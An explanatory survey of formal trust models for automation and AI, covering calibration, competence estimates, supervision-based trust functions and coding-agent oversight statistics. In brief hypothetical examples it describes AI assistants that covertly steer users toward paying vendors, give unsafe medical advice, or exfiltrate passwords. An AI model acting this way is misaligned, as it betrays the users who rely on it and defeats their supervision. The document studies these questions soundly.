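# Formal models of trust in machines: competence, human supervision and the steering of trust

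## A person supervising a machine: the basic notions

Formal models of trust in machines describe mathematically how far people depend on automated systems and how far they should. The subject grew out of the study of pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic equipment, and researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence. Some models calculate trust from how well the machine does its task and how much human checking the task still needs. Others treat trust as something that rises and falls with experience, and that an algorithm could push towards a chosen level.

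### A programmer and a coding agent

Programmers commonly work with AI coding agents, programs that write and change software and run commands on the programmer's computer. According to Anthropic, users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. When an agent proposes a change to the code that handles payments, the programmer can read every line, run the tests and skim the summary, or accept the change unread.

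*Competence*, written p, is the probability that the agent succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions. In this case, success means that the change works and breaks nothing else. The programmer does not know p and must use an estimate, *perceived competence*, written p̂. *Supervision*, m, is the checking, correcting and intervening that the programmer does while relying on the agent, measured by the effort it takes, for instance in minutes of reading. *Trust*, T, is the programmer's readiness to depend on the agent, while *reliance* is the observable act, in this case putting the change into the product. *Trustworthiness* consists of the properties of the agent that would justify trust. Competence is only one of these. An agent that writes excellent code but also copies passwords to an outside server is competent at coding and still untrustworthy.

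Trust and reliance can change separately. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on a survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that use of AI tools kept rising while trust in their output fell. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to the habit in software research of measuring trust by the share of generated code that developers accept. A developer who is short of time may accept code without trusting it. Even if acceptance did measure trust, it would not show whether the agent deserved it.

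Supervision is no easier to read off a single number. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that request permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. To test for that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. (Anthropic published the figure in support of replacing such prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose.)

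People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a model that counted only approvals would overstate the decline in supervision, because some of it has shifted to interruptions.

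### Two definitions, and where supervision belongs in them

Most models build on one of two definitions, both older than today's AI. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), written with managers and employees in mind, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party." Being vulnerable means having something to lose, but a person takes on that risk only when they act on their trust. In the model, the person compares their trust with the perceived risk of the situation and goes ahead if the trust is greater.

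Three judgements about the other party influence this willingness: ability, benevolence (whether the other wishes me well) and integrity (whether the other keeps to principles I accept). Ability corresponds to competence and is just as specific to the task. Mayer and colleagues point out that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Formal models mostly leave out benevolence and integrity and keep ability, because successes and failures can be counted.

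The other definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which applied ideas about trust between people to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". This attitude is part of a chain borrowed from psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the programmer believes that the agent's last thirty changes worked, feels confident about this one and intends to accept it unread, but may read it after all because a colleague asks about it. For Lee and See, trust is the confidence, while the willingness in Mayer and colleagues' definition corresponds to the intention, one link later in the chain.

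Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two definitions fit together, because a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against perceived risk. Their example is a driver who professes trust in a navigation system and then takes the usual road anyway. The driver need not be inconsistent, since the system may seem good and the usual road still seem the better choice. The choice of definition matters in practice to someone building a model, because a questionnaire can capture an attitude, whereas willingness shows best in choices with something at stake. Anthropic's experiment is hard to read as a measurement of trust because both definitions require vulnerability, and the testers had very little of it.

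Putting the attitude before the intention leaves open how supervision relates to trust, and researchers disagree more deeply about that. For Mayer and colleagues, trust does not depend on whether monitoring is possible. Monitoring counts as a lack of risk-taking, so researchers should reverse-score it. Lee and See make supervision part of the process by which trust grows or shrinks. Trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical. People may also watch a highly trusted machine less often, and their trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults, presumably because they miss some of them.

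Suppose an employer requires a programmer to review every change the agent makes, while a friend at another firm reviews nothing. In Mayer and colleagues' account, the two may trust the agent equally, because the rule only prevents the programmer from acting on that trust. In Lee and See's account, the reviews also give the programmer information, so the two people's trust will probably diverge as the programmer keeps finding mistakes that the friend never sees. Anyone who wants to compute trust from the amount of checking has to decide how to treat required reviews.

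Many philosophers go further than either definition. Baltes and colleagues describe an "anti-monitoring" view, on which trust involves exposure to betrayal. On this view, a person who keeps watch can be disappointed but not betrayed, so close supervision and trust exclude each other. Mayer and colleagues similarly warn that a strong control system can inhibit trust between people, because observers attribute an employee's good conduct to the system. This warning applies only partly to machines, because if a program behaves the same way watched or unwatched, checking it gives evidence of how it behaves unwatched.

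It is also unclear whether the older definition covers machines. Mayer and colleagues restrict it to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They write that a farmer who plants in the hope of rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. Lee and See, who were writing about machines from the start, accept that automation has no intentions and use the designers' purpose instead.

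### Misuse and disuse

Following Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See distinguish two kinds of failure in how people use automation. *Misuse* refers to failures that occur when people rely on automation inappropriately, having unknowingly violated a critical assumption about it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. *Disuse* refers to failures that occur when people reject what automation can do, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

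*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. *Over-trust*, trust that exceeds those capabilities, tends to produce misuse. *Under-trust*, which Lee and See call distrust, tends to produce disuse. These are only tendencies, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. For example, an operator who trusts a machine fully may still leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

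Over-trust can let faulty payment code go live, while under-trust wastes the reviewer's time. Suppose an agent gets 99 changes in 100 right and a careful review takes 20 minutes. A programmer who reviews all 100 changes spends about 33 hours to find one fault. That may be a reasonable use of time for payment code, but it clearly isn't for the colours of an internal web page. A model must therefore include what the person wins if the task succeeds, the *gain* G, and what the person loses if it fails, the *loss* L.

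It follows that more trust is not always better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in the questionnaire for *How Much Trust is Enough?*, which treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. They surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about payment by face. The study assumes that the best level of trust is moderate to high. It could not test this, because participants only watched a short video and had no chance to misuse the systems. The assumption is also in slight tension with calibration in Lee and See's sense, which has no fixed best range because the right level of trust depends on the machine. Defining and measuring that level exactly is a separate problem.

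### Two meanings of "control"

Mayer and colleagues mean oversight when they write of monitoring or controlling another party. Engineers have a related term, *supervisory control*, which comes largely from Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In supervisory control, a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives reports from it, while the computer runs the process on its own. The programmer and the coding agent fit this description well. *Supervision* is the less ambiguous word for the human's part, because "control" also names the mathematical and engineering theory of feedback. Some models of trust use feedback control in the opposite direction, with an algorithm acting on the person.

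A room heated by a radiator with a thermostat illustrates the basic parts of a control system. The *state* is the condition of the system at a given moment, here the temperature of the room. The *input* is what can be used to change the state from outside, here the heat from the radiator. The *output* is what an instrument can observe, here the thermometer reading. The *objective* is what the device should achieve, such as keeping the room as close as possible to 20 degrees. The *controller* compares the reading with the target and sets the heat accordingly. *Feedback* means that the output returns to the controller, so the effect of one action helps determine the next. Without feedback, the radiator would follow a fixed timetable and would not adjust if an open window cooled the room.

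| Part | Heated room | Steering of trust |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature | The *trust state*: the person's trust at this moment |
| Input | Heat from the radiator | What the machine shows or does, for example how much of its reasoning it displays |
| Output | Thermometer reading | Approvals, interruptions, answers to a questionnaire |
| Controller | Thermostat | An algorithm that estimates the trust state and selects the next display |
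| Objective | Stay near 20 degrees | Stay near a *target trust*, or get the most work done correctly |
| Feedback | The reading affects the next burst of heat | The person's response affects the next display |

In this scheme, a machine's *transparency* is how much information it gives about its evidence and reasoning, and a controller can raise or lower it.

The comparison is weakest at the thermometer, because trust is hard to measure. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the human operator as a system with inputs, outputs and hidden states, which include trust, workload, vigilance and boredom. They concede that all of these hidden states are hard to define precisely and to measure directly, and some critics dismiss them as folk psychology. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early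 in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The input was much the same, so something in the testers had presumably changed. It could equally have been trust or boredom, and the approvals alone don't show which.

Feedback can also occur without a controller. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust leads people to use a machine, using it lets them observe it, and what they observe changes their trust. Small initial differences in trust can then grow. An operator who starts with slightly more trust switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while another stays with manual operation and learns nothing that would change their mind. A controller of trust would be added to a loop that already runs without it.

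### From supervisory control to quantitative models

Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. According to Wang and Pinto, early researchers hypothesised that the quality of the automation affects trust, and that trust affects when a supervisor intervenes. From 1987 Muir developed this into a research programme on calibrating trust. As Beltrão and colleagues summarise it, designers should help operators to perceive trustworthiness, decide which functions to hand over, and readjust miscalibrated trust. Experiments on process control then showed that temporary errors could erode trust even when they did no lasting harm, and that trust comes in degrees. In 1992 Lee and Moray traced how trust fell after faults and recovered over time, a pattern that a simple equation could describe.

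The experimental literature then grew quickly. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from little more than a decade. They sorted the sources of variation in trust into a person's general disposition to trust, the situation, and what the person has learned about the particular system.

Part of the demand for numerical models of trust came from safety engineering. Field tests cannot cover every situation that a single-pilot airliner might meet, so engineers use simulation and proof. Wang and Pinto argue that these methods require a model of the human that a computer can process. One fairly early computational model in their survey expresses trust as a probability distribution over whether the system's actions are correct, given the system and its situation.

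## Competence, and what a person can know of it

A statement such as "this agent is 90% reliable" leaves out two things that a success probability needs: the task and the conditions. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, ran an online game that shows how much this can hide. People worked with a simulated drone that searched for targets. Some drones had high capability and some had low, and the chance of success depended on the weather:

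| Weather | More capable drone | Less capable drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

To describe the less capable drone with one number, an operator has to average its success rates across the three kinds of weather, weighting each by how often that weather occurs. The same drone averages 59% if nine missions in ten take place under clear skies, and 22% if the three kinds of weather are equally common. Neither figure matches its success rate in any weather, because it succeeds two times in three under clear skies and never otherwise. An operator who relied on the 59% would send it into the rain, where it always fails. A coding agent's average over page colours and payment code has the same problem.

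The average also depends on who picks the missions, because a count of successes doesn't distinguish ability from easy work. In the game, the drone chose between two locations that differed in weather and in number of targets. Xie and colleagues made some drones risk-seeking, so that they went after many targets even in bad weather, and made others cautious. A cautious drone of low capability tended to choose the easy location, and so succeeded more often than a risk-seeking one would have. At the end, participants said which of the four types they had worked with. Of those who had the cautious, less capable drone, 52.5% identified it correctly and 22.5% took it for the cautious, capable one. In a parallel group, whose members believed that another person was steering the drone, 25% identified it correctly and 52.5% took it for the cautious, capable one.

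### Reading a track record

Suppose the conditions do stay fixed. A programmer has watched an agent make 20 changes to the same kind of code, and 18 of them worked. The obvious estimate of its competence is 18/20, or 0.90, but 20 is a small number. Bayesian statistics offers a standard way to allow for that. The programmer starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each value then becomes more or less plausible according to how well it predicts the record. After s successes in n trials, the average of p, weighted by plausibility, is

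p̂ = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 18 successes in 20 this gives 19/22, or about 0.86. The formula amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and their influence fades as real trials accumulate: 180 successes in 200 give 0.896. The uncertainty around the estimate matters as well. After 20 changes, the central 95% of the plausibility lies between about 0.70 and 0.97, so the programmer cannot yet tell an agent that fails one time in four from an agent that fails one time in twenty. (The uniform prior is itself a choice. Someone who knew the agent from similar work would start with a narrower range.)

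It is easier to read too much into a perfect record. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, since any higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. For 100 faultless changes, the limit is about 3%. To establish at that confidence level that an agent gets at least 99 changes in 100 right, a programmer would need to see about 300 in a row without a fault.

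This is a serious problem when failures are rare and costly. Suppose an unchecked change saves $20 of the programmer's time if it works and costs $10,000 if it fails. Accepting changes unread then pays only if fewer than about one in 500 fail, and it takes roughly 1,500 faultless changes to rule out a higher rate. After 300 faultless changes, the expected loss could still be as high as $100 per change, five times the saving. Ordinary experience with a machine therefore gives a good idea of its frequent, cheap failures but very little information about its rare, expensive ones.

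Both calculations assume that the trials are alike, an assumption that fails if the machine changes or behaves differently when watched. They also assume that somebody notices the failures. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, point out that people may rely on an assistant for high-risk tasks in which they have no expertise, such as managing their finances, and may then be unable to challenge what it recommends. Such users would count some of the assistant's failures as successes.

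### What operators went by in a simulated dairy

Few people work out p̂ with a formula. In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray studied what operators of a simulated automated milk pasteuriser based their trust on. Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation for a replication, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In Lee's version, raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that comes out at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible by adjusting the heating and the pumps, and can set the pump rate by hand or leave it to the automatic system.

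Muir and Moray found that operators' trust ratings mainly reflected how competent they thought the automation was. According to Lee, Muir and Moray compared competence with responsibility, the expectation that the machine's motives are reliable, and competence better captured the meaning of trust. Operators' use of the automation closely matched their trust in it, and they worked by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

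Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered the operators' trust, even one that had no effect on the system's overall performance. A fault that happens to do no harm is still evidence about the machine, so even an operator who cares only about litres of milk has a reason to trust it less. Someone who counts only spoiled batches may need hundreds of runs to learn anything about a rare failure, whereas a pump that drifts from its setting and recovers gives a warning much earlier. Whether the operators lowered their trust by the right amount is harder to say, since that depends on how often such faults lead to real losses.

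The operators' distrust was also fairly selective. When they lost trust in one function of a component, they lost some trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component. They seem to have kept something like a separate estimate for each component, rather than one for the whole plant or one for each task.

Lee's replications make the effect of faults less certain. Lee concluded that the occurrence and type of failures could have relatively small effects on trust in this kind of task. The first replication had only 12 participants, all male students, so it may have missed an effect. People who grew up with automation may also be more forgiving of small faults than Muir and Moray's operators were in the 1980s.

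Perceived competence also strongly affects trust in language models. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) compares three levels of competence and three of warmth in these models. Raising competence from minimal to medium increased trust ratings by about 2 points, while the same step in warmth increased them by about half a point. Raising competence from medium to maximal added only 0.3 points. The levels may not be equal steps in p, but the result gives some reason to doubt any formula that makes trust proportional to competence.

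### Two formulas with competence inside

An early formula treats competence as something that reduces the trust a person needs. Marsh, in *And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter, explains a model that Marsh created in the early 1990s for software agents deciding whether to cooperate. The agent compares the trust it has in a situation with the trust the situation calls for, which Marsh calls the *cooperation threshold*:

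situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, importance is how much it wants the outcome, and general trust is an estimate from past dealings with the other party. The agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds the threshold. Marsh keeps the threshold between 0 and 1 by cutting off values outside that range.

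In the programmer example, the record of 18 in 20 gives a perceived competence of 0.86. If the perceived risk is 0.3, the importance 0.8, the utility 0.7 and the general trust 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.86 × 0.8, or about 0.28. The situational trust is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34, so the programmer accepts the change. If perceived competence fell to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 0.48 and the programmer would decline.

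Only the comparison between the two results has meaning, so the 0.28 is not a 28% chance of anything. The comparison also depends on scales that nobody has fixed, and a person who habitually rates risks at 0.6 instead of 0.3 would refuse the same change. Risk must cover only what is at stake and not the chance that the agent fails, or the formula would count competence twice. Marsh is relaxed about such choices and presents the model as the start of a conversation and a framework for people to adapt.

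One oddity, unrelated to the scales, is that importance cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. As long as importance is above zero, the programmer accepts whenever utility × general trust exceeds risk ÷ competence, however much the change matters. Marsh also offers a version that subtracts from the threshold the regret the agent expects to feel if it does nothing, and there importance does affect the decision.

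Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, put competence into trust itself. They were answering the economist Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. They concede that this would be right if trust were only a probability. But a father who wonders whether a young man is safe company for his daughter does not ask his son for a probability. He asks about the young man's character and upbringing, because the probability has to come from somewhere. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore build their *degree of trust* from three beliefs about the other party:

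degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity concerns the outside circumstances, ability is competence at the action, and willingness is whether the other party will do it. Willingness includes both intending to do the task and persisting with it. Each factor is the strength of a belief, between 0 and 1. A person relies on the other party if the product of the factors is high enough. Falcone and Castelfranchi's later paper, *Transitivity in Trust*, gives an example in which a trust of 0.6 is just enough to pass a threshold of 0.55.

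Suppose one coding agent has an ability of 0.88, with opportunity and willingness both at 0.99, and another has a willingness of 0.88, with ability and opportunity both at 0.99. Both products come to 0.86, the same as the estimate from 18 successes in 20. The first agent sometimes writes bad code, while the second writes excellent code but sometimes does something other than what the programmer asked. A track record measures the whole product, so it would be a mistake to enter 0.86 as the ability and then multiply by the other two factors.

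Castelfranchi and Falcone insist on this difference. They argue that a person might rely on one party and refuse another even when the overall probability is the same, and that the remedies differ too: training for someone who lacks skill, better motivation for someone who lacks the will. In their own model, the separate beliefs about skill and will capture this difference, but multiplying them gives both agents the same degree of trust and loses part of that information.

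Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they are independent. If each is a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.51. But the real chance of success is 0.8 if the same difficult tasks cause all three kinds of failure, and 0.4 if the failures never coincide. The factors are also not pure probabilities, because they reflect how much the person trusts each belief. *Transitivity in Trust* replaces the product with any function that preserves order, so that a stronger belief never lowers the degree of trust. This is easier to defend, but it no longer yields a number unless somebody chooses the function.

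### A capable machine with the wrong goal

The second coding agent raises the question of whether competence is enough for trust. Manzini and colleagues describe an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend who knows their preferences, but by design it is more likely to choose airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to the user. It could still make every booking without an error, so if the task is "book a flight on these dates", its competence may be 0.99.

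A defender of competence can reply that this is the wrong task. The user wanted the flight that suited them best, and the assistant does badly at finding it, so its competence is low. The reply is formally correct, because p always refers to a stated task, but it is less helpful in practice. The user sees that the flight exists and the hotel has a room, but never sees the better offers that the assistant passed over, so those failures don't enter the record. Greater skill can also make the result worse, since a more persuasive assistant can steer the user further from what they wanted. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's product, willingness can reduce trust to zero but no lower. Marsh lets trust go down to −1, which at least allows for a machine that is worse than having no machine.

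*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines *competence trust* as users' trust that an assistant has the skills and capabilities to do what it is supposed to do, and *alignment trust* as their trust that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Manzini and colleagues argue that trust is justified only if the assistant has the capabilities and also fits the user's values and interests, which requires developers who can build such an assistant and want to. Their notion of alignment includes the benevolence and integrity that Mayer and colleagues listed alongside ability.

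The boundary between incompetence and misalignment is not always sharp. Manzini and colleagues' example of accidental misalignment is a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice because its developers trained it on a forum where non-experts discuss illness. This could equally be called incompetence. The booking assistant is a clearer case of misalignment, because more skill would not fix the problem.

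Xie and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that people weigh a machine's capability and its appetite for risk separately. The 400 participants could let a drone choose its own location or spend points to steer it themselves. After five rounds of searching, they made similar choices for mapping and fire-fighting tasks, without seeing the results. Mapping called for the same capability as searching, while fire-fighting involved the same appetite for risk. Participants also rated the drone's capability, its appetite for risk and their overall trust. The analysis of delegation used the 200 participants who knew their partner was a robot.

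Both judgements predicted overall trust, capability more strongly than intention (coefficients of 0.42 and 0.18). Intention mattered more for the decision to delegate. Removing it from the statistical model damaged the fit roughly twice as much as removing capability, and a model with overall trust alone did nearly as badly as the one without intention. The odds of delegating rose by a factor of about 2.6 over the full range of the capability rating. The effect of intention depended on which option the participant preferred. Between a drone seen as not risk-seeking at all and one seen as fully risk-seeking, the odds rose about ninefold among participants who preferred the riskier option and fell to about a sixth among those who preferred the safer one.

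Participants also carried the two judgements over to new tasks somewhat differently. Their capability ratings shifted slightly less between searching and mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17). Their intention ratings shifted more between searching and mapping (0.22) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.16). The differences are small, particularly for capability, but they are in the direction one would expect if people kept separate estimates.

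A taste for risk is a mild kind of wrong goal, and the participants could lose only points and a possible $10 bonus. Still, a designer who corrected only their overall trust would miss much of the reason for their choices.

Shared values are not always enough for trust either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas. One advisor matched both the decision that a participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, and the others matched only one of the two. Participants then chose an advisor, or none, for new hypothetical tasks. They chose none 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf, even though the advisor that matched them in both respects was available. The study did not vary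 the advisors' skill, so some participants may have accepted an advisor's values but doubted its competence.

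## Trust measured by the supervision a person forgoes

Several philosophers have defined trust as relying on someone or something with little or no supervision. This definition makes trust easier to measure, because the hours a person spends checking a machine's work are fairly easy to count, while their beliefs about its skill or goals can't be observed directly.

### Relying without checking

Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, studied trust between programs, such as software buyers and sellers that trade with each other. A buyer that trusts a seller goes ahead with the purchase, while a buyer that doesn't must first spend time finding out about the seller. For Taddeo, trust is a property of the purchase, and its effect is to save the buyer effort, because the buyer neither does the job itself nor supervises the seller. (Taddeo rejects the more common view that trust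 links one party directly to another. On that view, anyone who trusted an eBay seller would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut.)

In Taddeo's model, the buyer's justification for not supervising the seller comes from the seller's record. The buyer divides the number of the seller's successful actions by the total number of its relevant actions and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that relying on the seller is no riskier than doing the job alone. Others don't trust a program without a record, but they may still deal with it, as Robinson Crusoe at first deals with Friday.

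Taddeo then calculates the level of trust from the effort that remains:

T = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the level of resources the trusting program uses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust is 1 when the program uses none, 0.125 at x = 0.25, zero at x = 0.5, and −1, the maximum of distrust, at x = 1. The cube allows for context. Taddeo suggests higher odd powers for friendlier surroundings, where programs supervise each other less, so a given amount of supervision is a stronger sign of doubt. The curve is a strange shape for a measure of trust, because the first tenth of the resources removes almost half of the trust, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 only moves it from 0.008 to −0.008. Taddeo offers no evidence that trust in a real system follows this curve, and the formula leaves out what the program stands to gain or lose.

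Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, apply the idea to people and AI, and separate the willingness to go without supervision from the belief that would justify it. *Simple trust* is being willing and planning to rely on another party without collecting or processing further information about it, as when a tourist follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that give good reasons for simple trust. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two, but people can have either without the other. For example, two colleagues from countries that were once at war may each believe, after working together, that the other is trustworthy, and still be unable to overcome their suspicion.

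Their example for AI is Diana, a data scientist who helps build a company's prediction system. She understands how the system works and can rely on its predictions without more testing, which is paradigmatic trust. If the model were inscrutable, she might want to invest in monitoring it. She lacks the expertise to judge whether the system will advance the company's business goals, so she may have only simple trust that it will, because her job requires her to go ahead.

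Ferrario and colleagues object that Taddeo defines trustworthiness too strictly, as a guarantee of good behaviour. Usually a person believes, without being certain, that relying without supervision will be worthwhile. They argue that judging this requires considering the benefit of success, the harm of failure and the resources needed for supervision, as well as the success rate. Their definition of simple trust still does not allow for degrees, so it excludes a person who plans even five minutes of checking.

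### A graded definition

In *How much do you trust me?* (2023), the same three researchers, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, later proposed a scale for trust. They started from the philosopher Baier's remark that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Someone who economises on supervision may still do some, so trust can come in degrees. They built their measure from four notions.

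A person relies on another party for a goal if both have that goal and the person believes that success is possible and depends partly on the other party's properties. Each case of reliance concerns one goal and a limited time, so a long working relationship is a series of such cases, each with its own level of trust. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his habits, did not rely on him in this sense, because he did not intend to tell them the time. A coding agent shares the programmer's goal at most in the sense that its developers built it to pursue such goals.

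**Planned supervision, m**, is the monetary cost of the supervision that the person plans at the start. It excludes the cost of researching a candidate's reputation beforehand and of any checking added later. If a programmer plans to skim a summary but finds a bug and reads every line, the extra reading affects m only if it changes how much supervision the programmer plans for the next task. Counting only planned supervision keeps m simple, but experienced users of coding agents seem to plan roughly to step in if something looks wrong, and such a plan has no obvious price in advance.

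**Perceived reliability, p̂(m),** is the probability of success the person expects with an amount m of supervision. p̂(0) is the probability they expect if the machine works alone, and their *confidence* is the probability they expect with the amount of supervision they actually plan. Confidence can rise because the person plans more supervision, which moves them along the curve, or because they come to think better of the machine, which raises the curve. Only a rise in the curve counts as more trust.

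**Stakes, S(m).** This is the expected gain minus the expected loss:

S(m) = p̂(m)G − (1 − p̂(m))L

G, L and p̂ are the person's own estimates. The stakes do not include the resources used for supervision. The stakes are positive whenever p̂(m) is greater than L/(G + L). Loi and colleagues speak of trust only in that case.

They then require any measure of trust to satisfy two axioms:

1. If the perceived reliability function stays the same, more supervision means less trust.
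2. If the amount of supervision stays the same, greater stakes mean more trust.

G and L are fixed in the second axiom, so the stakes can rise only if the person thinks the other party is more likely to succeed. The axiom may otherwise sound backwards, since people usually become more careful when more is at stake.

### The trust function

Many formulas would satisfy the two axioms. Loi and colleagues choose a family of them by asking how much trust a small addition to supervision takes away. They assume that the loss is greater when there is more trust to lose, and smaller when the stakes are higher:

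dT/dm = −T^q / S(m)

Trust starts at 1 when m = 0, which they call full trust, and the number q, greater than 1, sets how quickly it falls. The case q = 2 is easy to solve. Dividing both sides by −T² turns the left side into the rate of change of 1/T, so 1/T grows at the rate 1/S(m). It starts at 1, which gives

T = 1 / (1 + I(m)), where I(m) is the integral of 1/S from 0 to m.

The integral adds up one divided by the stakes at each dollar of supervision, from the first to the last. A dollar therefore adds more to I(m) where the stakes are low. The result depends both on the plan the person settled on and on how they think the other party would do with less supervision. Since m and S are both amounts of money, I(m) is a number without units, and trust is the same whether the amounts are in dollars or euros. Loi and colleagues complain that Taddeo never explains how quantities as different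 as effort and belief can produce a number without units.

To get a figure, one still needs a shape for p̂(m). The simpler of their two shapes is a straight line that rises until success is certain:

p̂(m) = (m + L + ε) / (G + L)

Here ε stands for the stakes without any supervision. Substituting this line into the formula for the stakes gives S(m) = m + ε, and the integral becomes the natural logarithm of (m + ε)/ε.

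### Claire's innovation project

Loi and colleagues give the example of Claire, a chief executive whose employees will carry out an innovation project. Success would bring G = $150,000 and failure would cost L = $100,000. Claire estimates the chance of success without supervision at 0.60, so ε is 0.60 × 150,000 − 0.40 × 100,000, or $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 on supervision, the equivalent of a few working days.

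Her confidence is then (65,000 + 100,000 + 50,000) / 250,000, or 0.86, and the stakes are $115,000. The integral is the logarithm of 115,000/50,000, about 0.83. Her trust is 1/1.83, or 0.55.

Claire is therefore 86% sure of success, but her trust is only a little over half of full trust. The two figures differ because the 0.86 describes the employees together with $65,000 of supervision, which contributes 0.26 of it. The measure of trust counts that supervision against them. Other plans that Claire could have made for the same project show the two moving in opposite directions:

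| Planned supervision | Confidence | Stakes | Stakes minus supervision | Trust (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.60 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1.00 |
| $20,000 | 0.68 | $70,000 | $50,000 | 0.75 |
| $65,000 | 0.86 | $115,000 | $50,000 | 0.55 |
| $100,000 | 1.00 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 0.48 |
| $150,000 | 1.00 | $150,000 | $0 | 0.41 |

With $100,000 of supervision, Claire would be certain of success, but her trust would be below one half. If she gave her employees a higher chance of success without supervision, 0.70, the same $65,000 would bring her confidence to 0.96 and her trust to 0.62. Both figures rise because the whole curve has moved up.

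The figure of 0.55 depends heavily on q, which Loi and colleagues set to 2. Claire's trust would be 0.61 with q = 3, and close to 0.43 with q just above 1. To find a person's q, they propose asking how much the person would trust the other party at two small amounts of supervision, with steps of perhaps $100 in Claire's case. Her answers for $100 and $200 should be about 0.998 and 0.996. But changing q from 2 to 3 would alter these answers by no more than one part in 100,000, and nobody can rate their own trust that finely. Larger steps help only a little, since even at $20,000 the two values of q give 0.75 and 0.77. The procedure is also partly circular, because it asks people for the quantity the formula is meant to calculate.

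Comparing trust figures is safer than relying on a single one, because trust falls as I(m) grows whatever the value of q. If Claire's integral is larger for one team than for another on the same project, and the same q applies to both, she trusts the first team less. Figures from different formulas, however, have no common scale. Taddeo's formula gives Claire's trust as −0.03, which is slight distrust, if the $100,000 that would make her certain counts as the maximum effort.

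### A dollar back for every dollar

According to Loi and colleagues, Claire wants to know the least supervision she needs to trust her employees. Their linear model doesn't determine this amount, because the stakes minus the cost of supervision are $50,000 for every plan in the table up to $100,000. Each extra dollar of supervision raises the probability of success by 1/(G + L), and moving from failure to success is worth G + L, so the dollar adds one dollar to the stakes. If Claire cares only about expected money, she has no reason to prefer spending $65,000 on supervision to spending nothing or $100,000. Success is certain at $100,000, so any spending beyond that is wasted.

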